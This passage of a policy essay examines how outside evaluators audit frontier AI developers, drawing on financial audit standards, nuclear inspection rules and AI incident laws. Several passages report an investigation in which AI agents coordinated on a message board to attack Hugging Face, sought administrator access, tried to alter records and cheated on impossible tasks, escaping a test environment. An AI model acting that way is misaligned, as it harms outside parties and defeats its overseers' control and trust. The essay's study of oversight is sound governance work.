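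In an ablation test, researchers remove part of the training data, train the model again and see whether the behaviour changes. METR describes these tests as helpful for especially thorough investigations. They give the best evidence of cause, but retraining a large model is expensive. They could also help answer METR's last question, whether the developer's planned remedy deals with the root cause. For example, if the developer plans to drop a set of training tasks, an ablation test can show whether dropping them works.

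METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggested that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. The August investigation was a narrower one.

The proposal covers the causes of a model's misbehavior well but the developer's own conduct less thoroughly. It includes the safeguards and the planned remedy, but The Decoder's list of what investigators could access doesn't include internal messages or risk decisions. An investigator who got everything on the list could fully explain an attack without learning that a manager had read a warning about it two months earlier.

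METR's later proposal for assessing unreleased models, published in October, is closer to standing access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that evaluators would ideally be able to use a developer's code and infrastructure much as "an employee studying similar questions" would. This includes the training code and simulation tools. The phrase is more precise than "employee-level" because it specifies which employee's access should be the benchmark.

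### What auditors and nuclear inspectors can demand

Financial auditors and nuclear inspectors have a legal right to much of the access that AI evaluators must negotiate. In the UK, section 499 of the *Companies Act 2006* gives a company's auditor access "at all times" to its books, accounts and vouchers. The auditor can also require whatever information or explanations she thinks necessary from the company's officers, employees and UK subsidiaries. Giving an auditor inaccurate information or failing to answer her without delay is a criminal offence.

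The auditor's right also covers people who held a relevant post at the time in question, so a finance director can't avoid the auditor's questions by resigning. AI evaluators would benefit from a similar right. OpenAI has since dismissed its technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, and an evaluator who could speak only to current staff couldn't interview him.

Auditors also secure their access by contract. ISA 210, the international standard on agreeing the terms of an audit, requires management to agree before work starts to provide all the relevant information it knows of, anything further the auditor requests for the audit, and unrestricted access to the staff she needs to question. If management won't agree, the auditor must normally decline the job. AI evaluators could adopt this rule without waiting for a statute. It would give them less leverage than auditors have, though,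 because the law requires many companies to have an audit, while a developer that loses an evaluator may lose only some good publicity.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations resident inspectors at nuclear plants. Under 10 CFR 50.70, a plant's owner must let them inspect its records, premises and activities. Inspectors get "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", once they identify themselves and comply with the security and safety rules. Staff at a reactor may not tell one another that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

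The owner must also provide a rent-free office where nobody can see or overhear the inspector, while the NRC supplies the furniture and communication equipment. Anthropic, in contrast, supplies the METR team's hardware, which protects Anthropic's files but could also let the company see what METR's staff open and search for.

In 1979 the NRC justified immediate access as a way to let inspectors carry out "unfettered reviews of work in progress", according to an NRC memo. An auditor mostly examines past transactions, but a resident inspector can watch a repair in progress. An embedded evaluator needs to do both, for example by reading last month's approvals and sitting in on a decision about a training run.

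#### The argument over escorts

The nuclear rule soon led to a dispute that could easily recur at an AI developer. In October 1979 Wisconsin Electric, which ran the Point Beach plant, told the NRC that it would comply by giving each inspector an escort after an entrance meeting. An inspector who came at night might have to wait while the company called somebody in. The company said the escorts were for safety, and it also worried about who would pay for any damage an inspector caused.

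According to the NRC's *Inspector Access to Facilities*, the commission's lawyers answered by comparing inspectors with employees. If new employees need training or an escort while they get to know the site, so does an inspector. After that, an inspector should be able to enter alone, and any delay at the gate beyond what employees face breaks the rule. As an exception, a plant could escort non-resident inspectors in vital, radiation and contaminated areas. For damage, the lawyers pointed to the commission's existing claims procedure.

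The same comparison would work well for AI. During the monitoring pilot, OpenAI employees accompanied the two outside researchers on site. Under the nuclear rule, OpenAI could justify this for the first few days, or for longer if its own engineers also needed an escort to read the same code. Damage is a harder problem, because a nonprofit evaluator couldn't realistically compensate a developer for a leaked training method.

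### One request for one document

Many security specialists would start from need-to-know access, or "least privilege", which lets each person see only what her task requires. OpenAI's November agreements follow this approach. According to thezvi, Apollo Research's access includes records of interventions in training and behaviours that OpenAI's monitors flagged.

The difference from employee-level access is clearest when an evaluator wants a particular document. Suppose an evaluator is investigating whether training rewarded the agent for leaving its test environment, and she wants the minutes of a meeting the developer's staff held on the Monday after the Friday restart.

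With employee-level access, the evaluator searches the developer's files for the name of the training run and finds the meeting minutes, which mention that the team had cancelled a test of the monitor a month earlier. She opens the note about the cancelled test, sees who wrote it and walks over to his desk. This takes about an hour, and nobody has to decide whether she may see either document.

With need-to-know access, the evaluator first has to learn that the meeting took place. An engineer happens to mention it, so she asks the developer's liaison for the minutes. He asks how they relate to her question, and she explains. The minutes also cover a product launch and a customer's complaint, so the liaison passes them to a lawyer. Nine days later she receives two paragraphs about training rewards. The lawyer has removed the paragraph about the cancelled test because it concerned monitoring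 and her agreement covers only training.

Everyone in this example behaved reasonably, but the evaluator never learned about the cancelled test. Under need-to-know access, the developer must judge what is relevant before the evaluator sees the material, and the evaluator often can't explain why she needs a document until she has read it.

Need-to-know access does have one advantage for the evaluator, because it leaves a record of requests and refusals. If her contract allows it, she can tell readers that she asked for 30 documents and received 22. With employee-level access, a search may skip files she has no permission to open, so she can't tell whether a document is restricted or doesn't exist. A developer could mostly solve this problem with little effort by giving her a list of the restricted folders and the reason for each restriction.

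### What developers fear, and the safeguards on offer

The developers' worries are mostly legitimate. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who can see a model's log-probabilities may be able to work out its size and parts of its design. An evaluator who knows how the safeguards work could leak information that helps attackers, and a malicious evaluator could use a model without safeguards to prepare a cyberattack. Supervising evaluators also takes staff away from other work.

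Charnock and colleagues suggest measures that other industries already use, including confidentiality agreements, background checks, accounts that expire automatically, rooms for reading documents on site, escorts, and logs of every file an evaluator opens. A dedicated liaison would reduce the burden on other staff. Charnock and colleagues conclude that developers can probably manage the risks, which seems right, although the evidence comes mainly from other industries.

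Theft of a model's weights would be the most serious loss, because the thief would have the model itself. It is also one of the easier risks to reduce, because an evaluator rarely needs her own copy of the weights. She can study many of the model's internals through an interface that does not expose the weights.

Customer data is mainly a reason to limit what an evaluator publishes. Financial auditors routinely read invoices with customers' names on them but don't print the names in their reports. If the evaluator only needs to know how an agent behaved, the developer can remove the names before sharing the transcript with her.

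The case for withholding legally privileged material has the best precedent, since even section 499 doesn't compel anyone to give it to an auditor. But privilege generally protects a lawyer's advice about an incident, not the server logs the advice was based on. An evaluator could therefore accept this exception and still insist on seeing the logs.

#### Evaluators who work for two developers

An evaluator could unintentionally pass a developer's methods to a rival, because good ideas are hard to forget. In October, Reuters reported that the measures under discussion included having a developer's employees observe embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once.

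Company observers would seriously damage the evaluation, because an engineer is unlikely to describe a colleague's mistake while another employee takes notes. The nuclear rule avoids this problem by giving inspectors a private office. A log of the files an evaluator opens would protect documents without discouraging conversation.

A ban on working at two developers is reasonable for individuals, but applying it to organisations would force METR to leave either Anthropic or OpenAI. The public would then lose an evaluator that could notice when one developer lacks a safeguard the other has.

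METR already restricts what its own staff can see. The rules it described in February 2026 sort information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted even within the organisation. When a developer gives METR an unreleased model, staff refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". Only the researchers working on that evaluation can query the model or read its replies. They can use most of METR's services only from approved devices.

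New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. The policy warns them about easy mistakes, such as putting a sensitive name in a calendar entry that appears on a meeting-room screen, or betting on a public prediction market about something they may know from work. Even saying that METR lacks access to a model can leak information, because a listener can use it to narrow down which models METR can access. Staff keep a log of slips and near misses and review what went wrong.

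These rules may prevent a METR researcher who sees a strange pattern in one developer's unreleased model from asking a colleague at another developer whether they have seen it before.

Evaluators also have to keep outsiders out of their own systems. METR (2026) disclosed in August that it had two notable security incidents earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model, but the key worked only for public models. Attackers later systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR investigated with its security consultants and believes that nobody reached sensitive information in either incident.

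The damage seems to have been small, and METR deserves credit for publishing an account. But the incidents confirm that evaluators are targets, and they will become more attractive targets as developers show them more. A break-in at METR would expose much less if Anthropic's secret files had never left Anthropic. This is a good argument for keeping such files on the developer's own devices, even though the developer may then be able to watch what evaluators do on them.

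### More documents than anyone can read

An evaluator who can open every record still needs time to read them. Jacob Krell, the security specialist who criticised the size of METR's team at Anthropic, has seen the same problem in security audits of large organisations. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he says that two auditors make real findings in the areas they reach, and that the rest is "sampling error dressed up as assurance".

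Suppose, as a modest illustration, that a developer produces 60,000 safety-related documents a year. Six evaluators who each read 50 a day would need 200 working days to read them all, with no time left to test a model or talk to anyone.

Random sampling works well for questions about widespread habits, such as whether engineers regularly skip a required form. Evaluators can read 300 randomly chosen documents in a day. If none of *n* randomly chosen documents shows a problem, they can be about 95% confident that the true share of documents with the problem is below roughly 3/*n*, which is 1% for 300 documents.

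The same result is also consistent with up to 600 documents that show a problem. If the only evidence of the Friday restart is one memo, a sample of 300 has a 0.5% chance of including it. Catastrophic risks may well depend on a few unusual decisions, which random samples are likely to miss.

Evaluators can do better by choosing a group of records small enough to check completely. If the monitor raised 40 alarms during the year, they might need only a couple of days to look for a written approval after each one. They would still need to confirm that the list is complete. If the engineer never logged the Friday alarm, the incident log would contain 39 alarms, all with the right paperwork, but the training records would show a stop and a restart with no logged alarm to explain them. The Hugging Face investigators used the same method when they compared OpenAI's transcripts with the message file.

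AI can read far more documents than people can, but it can't yet replace human reviewers. Mother Jones quotes Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators, saying that the work of the AI agents they used for analysis was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". People can reread a random sample of the documents the AI dismissed and estimate how often it was wrong to dismiss them. This catches frequent errors, but like any sample, it could easily miss a single crucial memo.

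Krell would judge Anthropic by whether it admits more evaluators as its models become more capable. A larger team could certainly review more material, but evaluators would probably have the best chance of finding a single hidden decision if an employee who remembers it could tell them which file to open.

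## How should a report state its conclusions and what it could not check?

Evaluators can't read every document or question every employee, so any conclusion they publish leaves something unchecked. Readers need to know whether the gap is minor or undermines the conclusion. Financial auditors have the same problem and deal with it by choosing one of four standard forms of opinion.

### The four forms of audit opinion

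The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) sets the rules for modifying an audit opinion in *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*, or ISA 705. An auditor who has enough evidence and finds no material problem gives an unmodified opinion, which states that the accounts present the company's finances fairly under the accounting rules it uses. Otherwise, she must modify the opinion.

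How an auditor modifies her opinion depends on whether the problem is material and whether it is pervasive. A problem is material if it could reasonably change a decision someone makes using the accounts, such as whether to lend the company money. If it is immaterial, the opinion stays unmodified. A problem is pervasive if its effects aren't confined to particular items, if they make up a substantial part of the accounts, or if they concern a disclosure that is fundamental to understanding the accounts. CPA Ireland, an accountancy body, stresses that whether a problem is pervasive is entirely the auditor's judgement.

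| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| **The auditor has evidence that the accounts are wrong** | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| **The auditor could not get enough evidence** | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

Suppose a company values its unsold goods at what it paid for them, but they would now sell for less and accounting rules require the lower figure. The auditor can calculate the error, which affects only a few lines, so she gives a qualified opinion that the accounts are fair except for the effects of this error. If the company leaves a subsidiary out of its group accounts, many of the figures are wrong, and she gives an adverse opinion that the accounts are not fair. If a fire has destroyed most of the records, she will probably disclaim, meaning that she gives no opinion.

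An auditor who qualifies an opinion because evidence is missing must refer to the "possible effects" of the matter, so that readers can tell the gap from a known error. She can't soften the qualification with "subject to", which the IAASB considers neither clear nor forceful enough. She must also name the form of modified opinion in the heading and explain why she couldn't get the evidence. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026), the Irish version, keeps all the forms of modified opinion for accounting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

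These distinctions would be useful in AI evaluation, because a headline writer could easily confuse an unsupported claim with a false one. In May 2026 METR found that Anthropic's risk report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research. An auditor would treat this as a lack of evidence, closer to a disclaimer than to an adverse opinion, which would mean that the claim was wrong.

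### Reasonable and limited assurance

The strength of a conclusion also depends on how much work went into it. A full audit gives reasonable assurance, which means high confidence but not certainty. The auditor inspects records, watches staff count the stock and asks banks to confirm balances. She then states her conclusion positively, saying that in her opinion the accounts are fair.

A review of a company's half-year figures normally gives only limited assurance. The accountant mostly questions management and looks for figures that seem unusual. She words her conclusion negatively, saying that nothing came to her attention that led her to believe the figures are wrong.

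Short tests of AI models usually support only the negative form, in which the evaluator reports finding no evidence of a problem. In Brundage and colleagues' example for AAL-1, a level they also call "limited", three weeks of testing found no evidence that the model reliably helps with novel cyberattacks. An evaluator who shortens "we found no sign that the model sabotages research" to "the model does not sabotage research" is claiming reasonable rather than limited assurance without having done any more work.

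An AI evaluator also has to say how long a conclusion will remain valid. A financial auditor's opinion covers a year that is over, but AI developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to come with a list of the assumptions behind it and to lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. For example, a finding that a monitor covers everything a developer's agents can do might lapse as soon as the developer gives those agents a new tool.

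### Why a signed statement is not enough

Under ISA 580, the international standard on written representations, managers sign a letter to the auditor before she signs her report. In it, they confirm that they have met their responsibility for the accounts, given her all the relevant information and access they agreed to, and recorded every transaction. If they refuse to confirm this, she must disclaim an opinion.

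The auditor needs the letter as evidence, but it is not sufficient on its own for any matter it covers, and it doesn't reduce the other work she has to do. A finance director may sign a false letter because he is dishonest or because he mistakenly believes it.

AI evaluators also depend on statements from management. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI gave the evaluators its reasons for choosing the start and end dates, but only the reason for the end date was supported by other sources. OpenAI said it chose 13 July as the end because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened then. Hugging Face separately reported cutting off access that day, and the agents' transcripts were consistent with this. OpenAI said it chose 26 June as the start because a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems that day. METR noted that confirming this was out of scope.

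A report should show in each sentence whether the evaluator checked a claim or has only the company's word for it, for instance by writing "OpenAI states" in the second case. This will matter a lot for Apollo Research's reports, because one of the two ways Apollo can publish what employees tell it is with a formal attestation from OpenAI, which allows publication but does not verify the claim.

### What evaluators have proposed to put in a report

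Researchers on AI evaluation have so far worked more on what a report should contain than on how it should word its conclusion. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 25 earlier papers and interviewed ten experts to design a checklist that an evaluator could publish separately or build into an existing report. The checklist has six groups of fields. Throughout, the evaluator should justify her choices, state her assumptions and acknowledge the limitations.

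| Part of an audit card | What the evaluator reports |
|---|---|
| **Auditors** | Expertise and background |
| **Scope** | Version and parts of the system; purpose and type of evaluation; plans to repeat it; changes that would make it out of date |
| **Method** | Set-up; why the tests measure the ability or risk in question; how to interpret the scores |
| **Access and resources** | Black-, grey- or white-box access; documents; anything off limits; time, staff and computing |
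| **Integrity** | How the auditors got the job; conflicts of interest; pay; contract terms such as nondisclosure agreements |
| **Review and communication** | Who checked the work; how to send corrections; plain summary; definitions; who receives which results |

Staufer and colleagues also scored 20 existing reports on frontier systems, some by developers and some by outsiders, published between 2023 and early 2025. Each part could score 0, 1 or 2, and the average was 0.86. Reports scored highest on limitations (1.30) and scope (1.25) and lowest on access (0.35) and integrity (0.15). Thirteen of the 20 gave no information about access, and 17 gave none about integrity. Readers need these two parts most when judging an embedded evaluation, because the developer controls the access and negotiates the contract. The sample is old, though, and METR's 2026 reports describe access and integrity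 in much more detail.

STREAM is a narrower and more technical standard for model reports, the documents that developers publish alongside new models. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set it out in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts. Its first version covers benchmark tests (fixed sets of questions) of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. Its 28 criteria fall into six categories, and some apply only to certain kinds of test.

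| STREAM category | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| **Threat relevance** | The threat the test concerns; results that would rule a dangerous ability in or out; a sample question and response |
| **Test construction and scoring** | Number and type of questions; how the grading criteria came about; who or what did the grading, and how well graders agreed |
| **Elicitation** | Exact model version; safeguards active during the test; techniques for getting the model's best performance |
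| **Model performance** | Representative scores; uncertainty and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| **Baseline** | Human performance on the test, or a reason for leaving it out and another comparison |
| **Interpretation** | Overall conclusion and the evidence for it; what would prove it wrong; predictions for the near future; time allowed for interpreting results before release; notable disagreements |

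STREAM's interpretation category would carry over best to embedded work. An evaluator who writes down in advance what would prove her wrong can't later weaken that standard unnoticed, and a field for disagreements lets a dissenting team member record her view. STREAM also sensibly has the developer leave out details that are too dangerous to publish, show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the report.

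Both standards measure how fully a report describes an evaluation, without assessing the evaluation's quality. Under the audit card marking scheme, a report earns full marks for review if it discloses and justifies the lack of outside review. STREAM's first version covers only benchmark tests, so it has no field for a refused interview or a missing log.

#### Proposals from 2026

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, September 2026) recommends that embedded evaluators publish a detailed report at least every quarter. Each report would give the scope, the findings and supporting evidence, the main limitations and uncertainties, and any recommendations the developer has not yet addressed. It would also state whether any redactions are material to the conclusions. The developer would then publish a follow-up stating which recommendations it will adopt and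 how, and report its progress periodically.

The list of unaddressed recommendations is a good addition because it lets readers compare one quarter with the next. If the same weakness appears in three reports in a row, readers can see that the developer has been slow to fix it, even if the evaluator doesn't criticise the developer.

*Frontier Lag* (2026) proposes VERSIO-AI, a 13-item specification for reporting individual tests in academic papers. Its three core items are the exact model version, how the tested model's capability tier relates to the claim, and, where relevant, whether the model's reasoning mode was on. The paper suggests that journals reject submissions without these three items, and estimates that they would add about two sentences to a typical paper. Without them, a reader may take a poor result from an old or weak model as a fact about AI in general.

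*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) proposes four reporting fields and tells evaluators what to write when they can't satisfy one. If scores were still rising when the evaluator's computing budget ran out, she should report that, so readers know the result is a lower bound on the model's ability. Contamination means that a model gets hold of a test's answers instead of working them out. An evaluator who didn't control for this should write "not controlled", which is a legitimate answer. If she claims to have controlled for it but the model had network access or nobody reviewed the transcripts, the claim counts as an assumption.

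According to *Benchmark Contamination*, OpenAI's 2026 playbook requires third-party assessments to disclose the system tested, its tools and supporting software, the elicitation methods and the validity checks, but none of these items concerns what the company withheld.

### A worked example

The following example applies the audit forms to the Hugging Face investigation. The evaluators issued no opinions of this kind and might well choose differently.

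An auditor would start with the scope limitations, meaning the evidence she needed but could not obtain. ISA 705 sorts them by cause: events outside the company's control, the nature or timing of the auditor's work, and restrictions by management. The cause matters because a restriction by management may be a sign of fraud. Being unable to carry out a procedure is not a scope limitation if the auditor got sufficient evidence another way.

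| What the evaluators could not do | Main cause | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Run the main model | OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it | None that answers the same questions |
| See all the agents' activity on the message board | Technical resets erased parts of many transcripts | A bit over 90% of the activity |
| Rule out changes to the message file | OpenAI copied it after agents had gained the power to alter it | Transcripts with failed attempts and no successful one |
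| Get exact times for agents' actions | OpenAI said this was not feasible in the time available | Reconstructed times, which the team checked against 20 exact ones |
| Read every transcript themselves | Huge volume and six days on site | Analysis by an AI model, with spot checks |

The reconstructed times are probably good enough that an auditor would not count the missing times as a limitation. The other four gaps remain, and how much they matter depends on the claim.

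**Claim 1: about 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.** Readers use these figures to judge the size of the coordinated effort. The agents also communicated in other places, which the evaluators believe carried a small minority of the traffic. Another 20 attackers would hardly change a reader's view, but a large group that organised itself in those other places could, so the possible effects are material.

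The missing records don't seem pervasive, because the evaluators traced nearly all of a random sample of messages to their authors. A qualified opinion is therefore appropriate, and could read: "Except for the possible effects of the missing records described below, about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack."

This choice assumes that the AI model's mistakes were scattered. If the model had misled the evaluators systematically, every figure could be wrong, and a disclaimer would be the right choice. The evaluators saw no sign of lying but were not confident that they would have noticed it. Tracing messages is fairly good protection for a count of agents, but the case for a disclaimer would be stronger for a claim about the agents' motives, which depends much more on the AI model's summaries.

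**Claim 2 is that the agents would not have attacked Hugging Face if their test tasks had been possible.** This would make the incident look like the result of a faulty test, a much more comfortable explanation for a developer. The claim has some support, because METR found that the agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually been given a task that was impossible by mistake.

To test the claim, the evaluators would have needed to give the main model tasks it could complete and see what it did, but they couldn't run the model. They might instead have compared the attackers with agents that ignored the message board. However, OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the analysis generally covered only those that had used the board. The missing evidence concerns the whole claim, so its possible effects are material and pervasive.

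A disclaimer is appropriate here and could read, "The evaluators express no conclusion on whether the agents would have attacked Hugging Face if their tasks had been possible, because they could not run the main model or study a comparison group." An adverse opinion would be wrong because nothing shows that the claim is false.

ISA 705 normally forbids an auditor who disclaims an opinion on a company's accounts as a whole from giving a clean opinion on one part of them in the same report, because the two would contradict each other. If she hasn't disclaimed an opinion on the accounts as a whole, she may disclaim one on the company's yearly results and still give a clean opinion on its financial position. Evaluators could likewise give separate conclusions on separate claims. They should then avoid an overall verdict such as "the investigation confirmed OpenAI's account", which would make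 a weaker conclusion seem as well supported as a stronger one.

Evaluators would give no opinion on subjects excluded from their agreement. The agreement left out whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, so the evaluators had no opinion on that to qualify or disclaim. Financial audit is stricter, because a company can't remove inventory from its accounts to keep the auditor from counting it. If managers bar the auditor from the warehouse, she has to consider modifying her opinion. An AI developer can negotiate an awkward subject out of the agreement before work begins, and the final report may then look cleaner than if the evaluators had covered the subject and met an obstacle. Evaluators can reduce this effect by listing the exclusions, and who asked for each, beside the conclusions.

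### An opinion measured against what?

The comparison with financial audit has a serious weakness. The auditor in the earlier example could call the stock valuation wrong because accounting rules prescribe how to value stock. AI safety has few such rules. When a developer claims that a model poses "very low" risk, there is no agreed standard for how low that is or how much evidence the claim needs.

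The evaluator also lacks an agreed method. Goyal and colleagues list the absence of clear standards for an effective audit among the known obstacles to auditing AI. Even materiality is harder to judge, because a financial auditor usually starts from a percentage of profit or revenue, and catastrophic risk has no such starting figure. From the same evidence, one competent evaluator could reach an unmodified opinion and another an adverse one without either breaking a rule. A formal-looking opinion might give readers more confidence than the evidence justifies.

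Evaluators can check whether a developer does what it says. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors verify a company's claims and compare its practices with its stated policies, with regulations and with industry best practice. For example, a developer might require written approval before anyone restarts a training run after an alarm. If evaluators find approvals for 39 of 40 alarms, they can report that the developer followed its rule in all but one case, without having to determine how much the rule improves safety.

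The reply works well for commitments as specific as that one, but many are vaguer. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's policy as promising evaluation by "external parties as appropriate", and OpenAI's as promising work with third parties "when available and feasible". An evaluator could hardly ever find a breach of either. Developers also have an incentive to write weak rules, because a developer with strict rules may receive a qualified opinion for one lapse while a developer with almost no rules receives a clean one.

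Outside criteria would help with this, and some are beginning to appear in law. Illinois' SB 315, as Charnock and colleagues describe it, requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with its requirements. These include publishing a framework that describes how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The developer still decides much of what the framework says, but can't avoid the audit by making no commitments.

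Until there are better criteria, evaluators could borrow a distinction from ISA 705. Under some accounting frameworks the auditor states that the accounts "present fairly" the company's position, while under others she states only that the company prepared them according to the rules. The second wording suits AI evaluation for now. An evaluator can conclude that a developer followed its restart procedure, then say under a separate heading whether she thinks the procedure is adequate and why. If a commitment is too vague to test, she can report that as a finding.

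## Which findings should go to the board, to regulators and to the public?

An evaluator who discovers that a developer ignored its own restart procedure has to decide whom to tell. Suppose the engineer's unapproved Friday restart had been worse: the agent got out of its test environment for an hour, and the engineer's manager heard about it on Monday and told nobody. A financial auditor who found a serious illegal act at a public company would have to report it to the board and, if the board did nothing, might have to report it to the government. As of December 2026, an AI evaluator has almost no such duties, because the laws on AI incidents leave the reporting to the developer.

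### The line to the board

Many large companies employ internal auditors to check whether the company's controls work. Their professional body, the Institute of Internal Auditors, published its Global Internal Audit Standards in January 2024. Internal auditors judge their own employer, and the standards are meant to compensate for this by giving them direct access to the board. The board authorises the appointment and removal of the head of internal audit, and lets her raise sensitive matters without senior managers present. At least once a year, she must confirm to the board that her team is still independent within the company.

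Under the standards, if the head of internal audit concludes that managers have accepted more risk than the company's limits allow, she discusses it with senior management first. If they don't resolve it, she must take it to the board. She isn't responsible for fixing the problem, and the escalation ends with the board unless the law requires it to go further.

Developers' published policies have given internal evaluators only a limited route to the board. Under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force in 2025, staff could anonymously report a breach of the policy to the executive responsible for it, who passed substantial cases to the board. Complaints about that executive could go to a board member. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal advisory group made recommendations to the company's leaders, whose decisions the board could reverse. At both companies,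 a finding would normally reach the board through an executive who might have reasons to play it down.

The EU's Code of Practice goes further by requiring each signatory to make someone responsible for assuring its board, or a similar independent body, that its risk management is adequate. The Code suggests an internal audit function for this. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code, xAI signed the chapter that contains this commitment, and Meta declined to sign. Under the White House Accord, each of the six signatories should also have a board committee that oversees the internal checks. How useful that committee is will depend largely on whether internal evaluators can speak to it in private.

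Outside evaluators may now have better access to OpenAI's board than employees do, since the November agreements let evaluators talk directly to its Safety and Security Committee. An employee who discovered the Friday restart might have to report it through the manager who kept quiet about it.

### How an auditor's finding reaches the regulator

Section 10A of the US Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995, sets out what the auditor of a public company must do if she comes across signs of an illegal act:

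1. She determines whether an illegal act is likely to have occurred and, if so, how it could affect the accounts.
2. As soon as practicable, she informs the appropriate level of management and makes sure that the board's audit committee knows, unless the matter is clearly inconsequential.
3. She may then conclude that the act has a material effect on the accounts, that neither senior management nor the board has put it right in good time, and that this failure will probably force her to modify her report or resign. If so, she reports these conclusions directly to the board as soon as practicable.
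4. The company has one business day to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and must give the auditor a copy of the notice.
5. If she has no copy by the end of that day, she has one more business day to send her own report to the SEC. She can resign instead of staying on, but she still has to send the report.

The company therefore gets the first chance to report itself, and the auditor only has to check whether the copy has arrived. Shareholders can't sue the auditor over what she tells the SEC in such a report.

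Only the final deadlines are strict. "As soon as practicable" could mean weeks, and the one-day limits apply only once all the conditions in the third step are met. Auditors rarely get that far. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2003 that the SEC had received only about 30 of these reports in seven years. This may be because companies fix the problem once an auditor mentions the SEC, or because auditors avoid reaching a conclusion that would oblige them to report a client.

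A version for AI would be easy to draft. The evaluator would tell the head of safety about the restart and go to the board if nothing was done. The developer would then have one business day to notify a regulator. If it didn't, the evaluator would notify the regulator.

The trigger is more difficult, because section 10A starts from an illegal act and few AI safety rules are law. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, partly closes this gap by requiring a large developer to comply with the safety framework it publishes (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). If the framework promises written approval for every restart, the Friday restart may well have broken state law. But SB 53 requires reports only of certain incidents, which do not include breaking the framework.

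### What the AI laws require

In December 2026, only two of the laws below, the EU AI Act and SB 53, required developers to report incidents. The New York and Illinois requirements take effect in January 2027.

#### The European Union

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. An incident is serious if it leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

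The Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". After learning that its model was involved, a developer that has signed the code has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

Outside evaluators have no reporting duty under the Act or the Code. Their findings mostly reach the AI Office through the developer, which must include any available reports from them in the risk documentation it submits, as far as confidentiality allows. The Act also lets a scientific panel of independent experts send a "qualified alert" directly to the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026, presumably as this panel, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify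 AI* (2026). An embedded evaluator could take a concern to one of these experts if her contract allowed it.

#### California

Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Large developers must also send the Office a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, about every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The Office restricts these summaries to staff who need to see them, and both the summaries and the incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

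Members of the public can report critical safety incidents too. This presumably includes outside evaluators, so they have a right to report but no duty. The right is fairly weak, because the Office "shall review" reports from developers but only "may review" reports from the public. A confidentiality agreement might also stop an evaluator from reporting.

California added two laws on auditors in September 2026. The first, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), requires anyone who audits an AI system's controls for compliance with state law to register from January 2029. The auditor's report must cover whether the company followed its own safety protocols and describe material gaps in the evidence or access. But the auditor gives this report to the company under audit. In the restart example, she would be telling the developer something its manager already knew, and she would have no duty to tell anyone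 else.

The second law, SB 813, has the state designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The state must have its criteria ready by January 2028. Each organisation then reports every year to a state agency and the legislature. According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), these reports cover the organisation's methods, funding and governance, but needn't mention anything it found at a developer. The law also doesn't require any developer to hire one of these organisations.

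#### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The final version, signed in March 2026, adopts some of California's key definitions and gives rule-making power to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). A developer may be able to comply by meeting a federal standard that the office has designated, but it must still send the office copies of any incident reports it makes under that standard (IRMI, *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*). The office will also assess large developers and issue annual reports, according to Government Technology's description of the act as first signed.

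Illinois' SB 315 also gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the period starts when the developer learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident occurred, so the developer can't wait until it is certain. Reports go to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general.

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require a yearly outside audit, starting in 2028, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The audit report goes to the developer, which gives the state a copy "upon request", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty for a first violation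 of the Illinois act at $1 million.

The auditor would probably have to record the Friday restart in that report if it broke a rule the act requires the developer to follow. State officials would then see it if they asked for the report, but a restart in January might not appear in an audit report until the following year.

#### The federal proposal

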